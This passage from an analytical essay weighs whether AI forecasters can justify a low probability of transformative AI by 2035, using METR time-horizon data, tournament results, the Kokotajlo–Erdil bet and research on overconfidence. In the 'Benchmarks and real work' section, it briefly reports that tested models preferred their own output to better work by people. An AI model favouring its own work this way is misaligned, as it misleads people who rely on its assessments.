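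The same rule of slowing growth therefore allows both 2034 and 2049, depending on how fast revenue is growing when the slowdown begins. AI companies will probably also charge less than the wages they replace, so automation would be complete at a lower revenue. A forecaster can reasonably expect a slowdown and have a late median. But to get under 10 percent by 2035, she also has to rule out a fast start, and revenue has grown fast in 2026.

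Another of Erdil's observations may be out of date. In April 2025, the AI industry earned about $10,000 a year for each H100 or equivalent, roughly world output per person, and this hadn't risen since ChatGPT appeared. He took this as a sign that AI wasn't about to become much more productive than people for a given amount of compute. If OpenAI and Anthropic reach $200 billion in revenue, and their computing power grows about fourfold this year as Epoch AI expects, they will earn about $18,000 per H100. The comparison is loose because his figure covered the whole industry, but it suggests that revenue per H100 has begun to rise.

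Erdil doubts that AI will arrive early by speeding up its own development, because a researcher's job involves much more than writing code, experiments need computing power, and many improvements in algorithms work only at large scale. An Epoch AI report from July adds that millions of automated researchers would have to divide up their work and recombine it, which could hold up progress even if there were plenty of them. Wiblin relays a researcher's remark that some tasks that took a year during his doctorate a decade ago would now take an afternoon. The better tools behind such speedups have spread through the whole field, but progress has stayed roughly steady.

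The evidence from inside the companies is mixed. By mid-2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing 80 percent of the code the company adopted, and each employee was shipping eight times as much code as 18 months before. But Anthropic also compared research directions its staff had chosen with those its model Claude Mythos would have suggested. AI judges preferred the model's idea 64 percent of the time when the staff had gone wrong, but only 20 percent of the time when the staff thought they had chosen well. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at market prices, has been doubling roughly every month, but this is weak evidence of how much faster their research is going.

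Erdil gave about 10 percent to a tenfold software-driven acceleration within a decade, and METR recently estimated only a twofold acceleration for Anthropic. A forecaster could accept all of Erdil's reasons and set that 10 percent to zero. Even if every such acceleration would have led to the full automation of remote work, the other 20 points of his 30 percent would remain, because they don't depend on AI improving itself. Rescaling them gives 22 percent.

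### Adoption lags and deliberate limits

All the arguments so far concern AI's capabilities. A narrow left tail is much easier to defend for AI's effects on the economy, because new capabilities take time to spread.

The blogger Scott Alexander forecasts AI's capability and its adoption separately in *My AI Opinions* (2026). He gives a 25 percent chance that AI will be intelligent enough for 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, a 50 percent chance by 2034 and a 75 percent chance by 2045. He then estimates what he calls the diffusion gap, the time from that point until AI does half of those jobs. He gives the gap a 25 percent chance of lasting less than 3 years and a 50 percent chance of lasting less than 10. Personal computers took about 20 years to reach most jobs after becoming invaluable for them, but AI has so far spread faster.

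Alexander's figures imply about a 52 percent chance that the capability arrives by the end of 2035. The chance that AI is doing half of all knowledge work by then is only 18 or 19 percent, if the lags between the two don't depend on when the capability arrives and the probability is spread evenly between the points he gives. For a forecaster whose median for the capability is 2045, with σ = 1, the chance of the capability by the end of 2035 is 22.7 percent, and with the same lags the chance that AI is doing half of all knowledge work is about 5 percent.

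The lag matters just as much if 2045 is her median for the economic change itself. Suppose she is sure that the economy will change all at once, but at least five years after the capability arrives. The capability must then arrive by the end of 2030 for the economy to have changed by the end of 2035. With σ = 1 for the capability, the probability of this is 10.5 percent, or 7 percent with a six-year lag. But these lags put her median for the capability at 2040 or 2039, so her low probability for the economic change depends on giving the capability itself a 33 to 36 percent chance by the end of 2035.

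This is also the best reading of the ten-step argument. Very capable AI could exist without cheap robots, enormous numbers of chip factories or a price below $25 an hour, but AI that does most of the world's work would probably need them.

AI could shorten the lag by doing much of the work of its own adoption. A company that wanted computers in the 1980s had to find people to install them, secure them and train the staff, whereas a sufficiently capable AI could do all that itself. Alexander thinks regulation is the main thing that could lengthen the lag, and it accounts for almost all the probability he gives to lags longer than ten years. But he notes that regulators have delayed Waymo's driverless taxis by only about five years. The forecaster may also care about something other than the economy, such as the arrival of superhuman AI. Alexander's median estimate for the time from this level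 of AI to AI that outdoes the greatest human experts in most fields is four years, so in most of his scenarios superhuman AI exists before ordinary AI has finished spreading.

Governments could also hold back the capability itself, a possibility the AI Futures Project's forecasts leave out. Wiblin reports that more than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies have signed a statement calling for the technical and political means to manage the speed of development. OpenAI, Anthropic and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have said they want to be able to carry out a coordinated pause.

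Whether such limits narrow the tail depends on how long they last. The last five steps of the ten-step estimate, which cover regulation, war and other disasters, together imply a 38 percent chance that none of these events delays AGI beyond 2043. Multiplying the σ = 1 forecast of 22.7 percent by that figure gives 8.6 percent by 2035, just inside the narrow range. But if a forecaster applies the same factor to 2045, her probability for that year falls from 50 to 19 percent, which moves her median well past 2045.

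A temporary halt fits her forecast better. If governments stopped companies from training more capable models until 2036, AI would be very unlikely before then and could follow soon after. But to bring 22.7 percent down to 10, she would have to assign a 56 percent chance to a halt that begins almost immediately and lasts nine years. *My AI Opinions* gives only a 15 percent chance that talks between the United States and China would produce a well-designed pause, even if the American government decided today that it wanted one. A nine-year halt with that probability would lower her forecast to 19 percent.

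## How earlier AI forecasts have fared

A forecaster who gives AI less than a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2035 thinks fast progress is unlikely. Forecasters have made similar judgements about smaller advances for years, and many of the dates they considered have now passed, so those forecasts can be checked. If they regularly gave fast progress too little probability, a forecaster with a low figure for 2035 has a reason to distrust it.

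### The 2022 tournament

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and domain experts answered 172 questions, 38 of which now have known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with those outcomes. Three questions were about language models' future scores on the benchmarks MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in dozens of academic and professional subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long passages). A fourth was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a standard it reached in July 2025.

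| What happened | Probability from domain experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Events with a 9 percent chance happen about one time in eleven, so no single row of the table proves a forecaster wrong. Four misses in the same direction look worse, but they are closer to one large miss than to four independent ones, because they all reflect language models improving faster than people expected.

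The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. So the forecasters did not underrate technology in general. Progress in hydrogen and carbon capture requires building plants, whereas a benchmark record requires only a new model. The forecasters' underestimates of benchmark progress are therefore somewhat weaker evidence that forecasts are too late for milestones that depend on robots and power stations.

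Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups did no better than two crude rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. Both rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. They are little help with AI timelines because they produce opposite forecasts.

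### A bet between Kokotajlo and Erdil

Over dinner after their 2023 debate, Kokotajlo and Erdil looked for an event they disagreed about sharply enough to bet on. Kokotajlo is a philosopher who doesn't code, but he had many ideas for machine-learning experiments. They settled on AI assistants becoming good enough to replace the engineers he would otherwise need, so that he would design the experiments and interpret the results while the AI wrote and debugged the code. Kokotajlo thought this would probably happen within four years, by late 2027. By Kokotajlo's account, Erdil thought it probably wouldn't happen within 15.

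The bet between Kokotajlo and Erdil involved no money. If the assistants came in time, Erdil would move towards Kokotajlo's view, and if they didn't, Kokotajlo would move towards Erdil's. Kokotajlo posted these terms and asked Erdil to confirm them. Neither seems to have declared a result, and the four-year period has almost a year left.

Kokotajlo's "probably" within four years means a chance of at least 50 percent. Erdil's "probably not" within 15 years means at most 50 percent, which implies at most 17 percent within four years if the chance is the same each year until it happens. Success within four years would therefore favour Kokotajlo by about three to one or more, and someone who had trusted both men equally should then trust Kokotajlo over Erdil by about 75 to 25. Failure would favour Erdil by at least five to three.

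The 2026 evidence points towards success. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for the evaluator METR that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation tasks. In a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of working time to speed up a model-training script. METR randomly assigned them either Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight. The pilot covered only one task and measured people working with AI, so it doesn't show what a philosopher could do without an engineer.

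Still, Kokotajlo will probably win, though the terms leave him to choose the experiments and interpret the results, the parts of research where AI remains weak. A win would be strong evidence about engineering but weaker evidence about the automation of all remote work, the subject of the original debate.

### Forecasts of task length in 2026

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, measured by how long it takes human experts, at which an AI agent should succeed with a given reliability. The agent should succeed half the time on tasks at its 50% horizon, and its 80% horizon is shorter.

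The spring 2026 expert panel forecast the longest 80% horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. That already exceeded the public's median, and the other two medians could be right only if progress nearly stopped for seven months.

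The size of the panel's error is harder to determine because METR has since changed its tasks. In November, Kinniment and colleagues put the best public models' 50% horizon at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and found that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. If the 80% horizon grew at that rate from May, it was nearly 11 hours by November 20, three times the panel's medians. It would also have passed eight hours in early October, which the median expert expected to happen in 2030. But in the spring, the best known 50% horizon was about eight times the best 80% horizon. If that ratio still held, a 50% horizon of 27 hours would imply an 80% horizon of 3.4 hours, exactly what the experts forecast.

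Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for the same year show how hard it is to correct a forecast after a surprise. In January her median for the 50% horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 60 percent chance of a figure between about 15 and 40. By March this seemed much too conservative to her (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR had put Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and the model had solved 14 of the suite's 19 longest tasks at least once. She now guessed more than 100 hours. METR's 27 hours is close to her January median and about a quarter of her March guess, so for now the January forecast looks better. But she had warned that METR would struggle to make tasks long enough to measure the true figure, and the new tasks are harder than the ones she had in mind, so her March guess may still prove right on the old scale.

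In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, that would change the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by only about four months.

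Doublings of the time horizon are not all equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared human time with the difficulty of 228 tasks for 26 AI systems, and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold step. This means some of the early growth in time horizons was easy to achieve, unlike the growth since March 2025, when the record was about an hour.

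In 2023, one reader of the Kokotajlo–Erdil debate predicted that in late 2027 AI would probably still fail at a software project that takes a person a week, because language models lacked long-term memory and couldn't explore and revise as people do. A working week is about 40 hours, so one more doubling from 27 hours would exceed it.

### Fast forecasts that slipped

Forecasts of very fast progress also have a mixed record. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had seen fairly compelling arguments that AI might complete eight-hour software tasks half the time by August 2025. AI missed that date, and Opus 4.6 reached that level about six months later. The length of software task that AI could complete half the time was doubling every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 185 days in 2024, but without the large jumps Greenblatt had thought possible.

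In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded the many dated predictions in their *AI 2027* scenario. They estimated that progress on the quantities they could measure had run at roughly 65 percent of the scenario's speed, and later revised the estimate to 75 percent. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, rises from 72 percent to 85 percent by mid-2025, but the actual score reached only 74.5 percent. AI had also sped up software research less than they predicted. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

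These misses give little support to a forecaster who puts very little probability on early dates. The scenario was published in April 2025 and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027, 2.7 years later. For the same events to finish after 2035, progress would have to be less than a quarter as fast as in the scenario. The forecaster can still argue that the earlier stages won't lead to the later ones at any speed, because the later stages depend on AI accelerating its own development. Being 25 or 35 percent behind schedule doesn't support that argument.

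Looking back at the 2023 debate, Cotra said that AI's performance on tasks of a few hours had improved almost twice as fast as she expected. But AI could handle coding tasks of more than an hour before an ordinary product could book flights, reserve restaurants and do simple shopping well enough for her to use it, and she had expected the opposite order. She wasn't sure whether this meant that benchmark results would translate poorly into real use, but said her timelines would have been as short as Kokotajlo's if such assistants had also arrived.

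The forecasts in a survey about 2025 erred in both directions. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. Lifland and Kokotajlo put the revenue error at about a factor of two. Early forecasts for one benchmark, a set of very hard mathematics problems called FrontierMath, were also too low. The best score was 2 percent until OpenAI's o3 scored 24 percent at the end of 2024, which already exceeded the median forecast for the end of 2025, according to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*. People who answered later gave much higher figures.

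Forecasters were about right on AI's test results but underestimated its revenue. The revenue error deserves more weight than it usually gets, because sceptics often say that AI does well on tests without being useful, and revenue is a rough measure of use.

### Medians that moved later, then earlier

The AI Futures Project's medians moved later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's date for an Automated Coder, which could replace a company's programmers, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The project gave two main reasons. New measurements led him to lower his estimate of the doubling time for METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered his guess at the length of task an Automated Coder must complete with 80 percent reliability, from three years of human work to one, because Opus 4.6 impressed him. The second change was a matter of judgement, and at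 four months per doubling it brings the date forward by about six months by itself.

The larger shift came in November, when Lifland and colleagues gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. In Kokotajlo's forecast at the start of the year, the chance of AI at the level of top experts had reached only 10 percent during 2027. Lifland and colleagues changed their minds because of METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up at Anthropic, from which they calculated that AI itself had sped up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, in the most aggressive of their models, the chance of this had been under 4 percent. By this estimate, even forecasters known for short timelines had given fast progress too little probability.

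The estimate is weak evidence for such a large move, though. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3. At 1.3, AI would account for a speed-up of about 1.2-fold, which would be much less surprising. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

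The wider expert panel also raised its forecasts, but by less. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the expected impact of AI by 2040 rose by 0.20 points on the ten-level scale for experts and by 0.39 for superforecasters.

A consistent forecaster can limit in advance how likely she is to make a large revision. If she gives 5 percent to AI by 2035, the chance that she will ever raise that estimate to 50 percent can't be more than one in ten, because otherwise the average of her possible future estimates would be higher than 5 percent. If the past year makes her think a revision that large is more likely than that, she should raise her estimate now.

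### Benchmarks and real work

No model met Epoch AI's standard for employees on any task in its November test, which is the best recent evidence that benchmark scores overstate what AI can do. Graders marked the work of six models by hand against that standard (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, though the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stopped after first attempts and had trouble identifying the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

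METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to design new tests of AI. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model by trial and error on tasks whose answers a computer can check, but it is much harder for a computer to check a choice of research direction. Kinniment and colleagues still found that models were improving on hard-to-score work.

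In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam (2026) compared time horizons estimated from models' benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google had released about AI's performance on work inside the two companies. At 80 percent reliability, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's for the same models. For the best models on September 1, the benchmark estimate was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central figure, implying that the latter was about 12 minutes. Naam adds that the gap grew between June and October.

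Some of that gap probably comes from the estimate. METR's own measurement in November was 27 hours at 50 percent reliability, so the 80 percent figure is presumably well below 26.7 hours. Some real requests are also impossible to complete. If one request in five lacks a necessary file, for example, no model can be 80 percent reliable at any length. Naam discusses this objection and the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead of the other two.

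Even if the factor of 133 is right, it amounts to about seven doublings. The real-work horizon would reach 26.7 hours in about two years if it doubled every 3.6 months, and in late 2033 if it doubled once a year. It would get there after 2035 only if each doubling took 16 months or more. So even a very large gap between benchmarks and real work needn't mean a long delay, unless the slow growth that Naam reports continues.

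### Intervals that are too narrow

Psychologists have asked people for ranges of this sort since the 1960s, mostly on questions with known answers, and have repeatedly found the ranges too narrow. In early experiments at Harvard, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked for ranges with a 98 percent chance of containing the truth. In several groups, the truth fell outside the range more than a third of the time, and training reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. In *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates* (2004), Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman found ranges that were sometimes only 40 percent as wide as they should have been. People did better when asked for the low and high ends separately.

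Experience doesn't seem to prevent overconfidence. For *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey collected more than 13,000 forecasts of stock-market returns from financial executives over about ten years. The executives' 80% intervals contained the actual return 36% of the time.

Suppose a forecaster has a 2045 median and an 80% interval that begins at the end of 2035. If her intervals were as unreliable as the executives', the truth would fall outside them 64 percent of the time. If early and late misses were also equally common, the chance of AI by the end of 2035 would be 32 percent instead of 10. Soll and Klayman's worst case gives a similar result. Making the interval 2.5 times as wide on the log scale, for a spread of 1.46, raises that chance to 30 percent and moves the interval's late end from 2067 to about 2150.

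The forecaster could fairly object to applying the correction mechanically to her own forecast, since her range already spans three decades and the executives were forecasting a single year. Too few forecasts of AI arrival have been resolved to show how much wider such ranges should be. But the research doesn't support narrowing a range because a wide one sounds uninformed.

### From benchmark surprises to a date

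A surprising benchmark result should raise the probability of transformative AI by 2035 only to the extent that the result was more likely in worlds where such AI arrives by then. Suppose a forecaster gave 5 percent, or odds of 1 to 19, before she saw any of these results. If the results were twice as likely in those worlds as in the others, her odds become 2 to 19, or 9.5 percent. If they were three times as likely, her probability rises to 14 percent, and if they were equally likely, it stays at 5 percent. She should make this adjustment only if her original forecast predates the results, because a forecast made this month should already account for them.

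Nobody can measure that ratio directly. The tournament does little to help estimate it, because the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their beliefs about long-term risk. A good record of forecasting MATH and MMLU results therefore doesn't show whose forecasts for 2035 to trust.

The ratio must also differ between milestones. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took METR's findings about Anthropic as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but as only moderate evidence that progress would then accelerate to superintelligence. He argues that a twofold speed-up without a shortage of computing power for experiments rules out the most pessimistic views, but that the shortage could still come later. Economic growth is even further removed from what METR tests. A forecaster who was wrong about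 mathematics and coding has learned a good deal about when AI might replace programmers, but much less about when economic output might grow by 30 percent a year.
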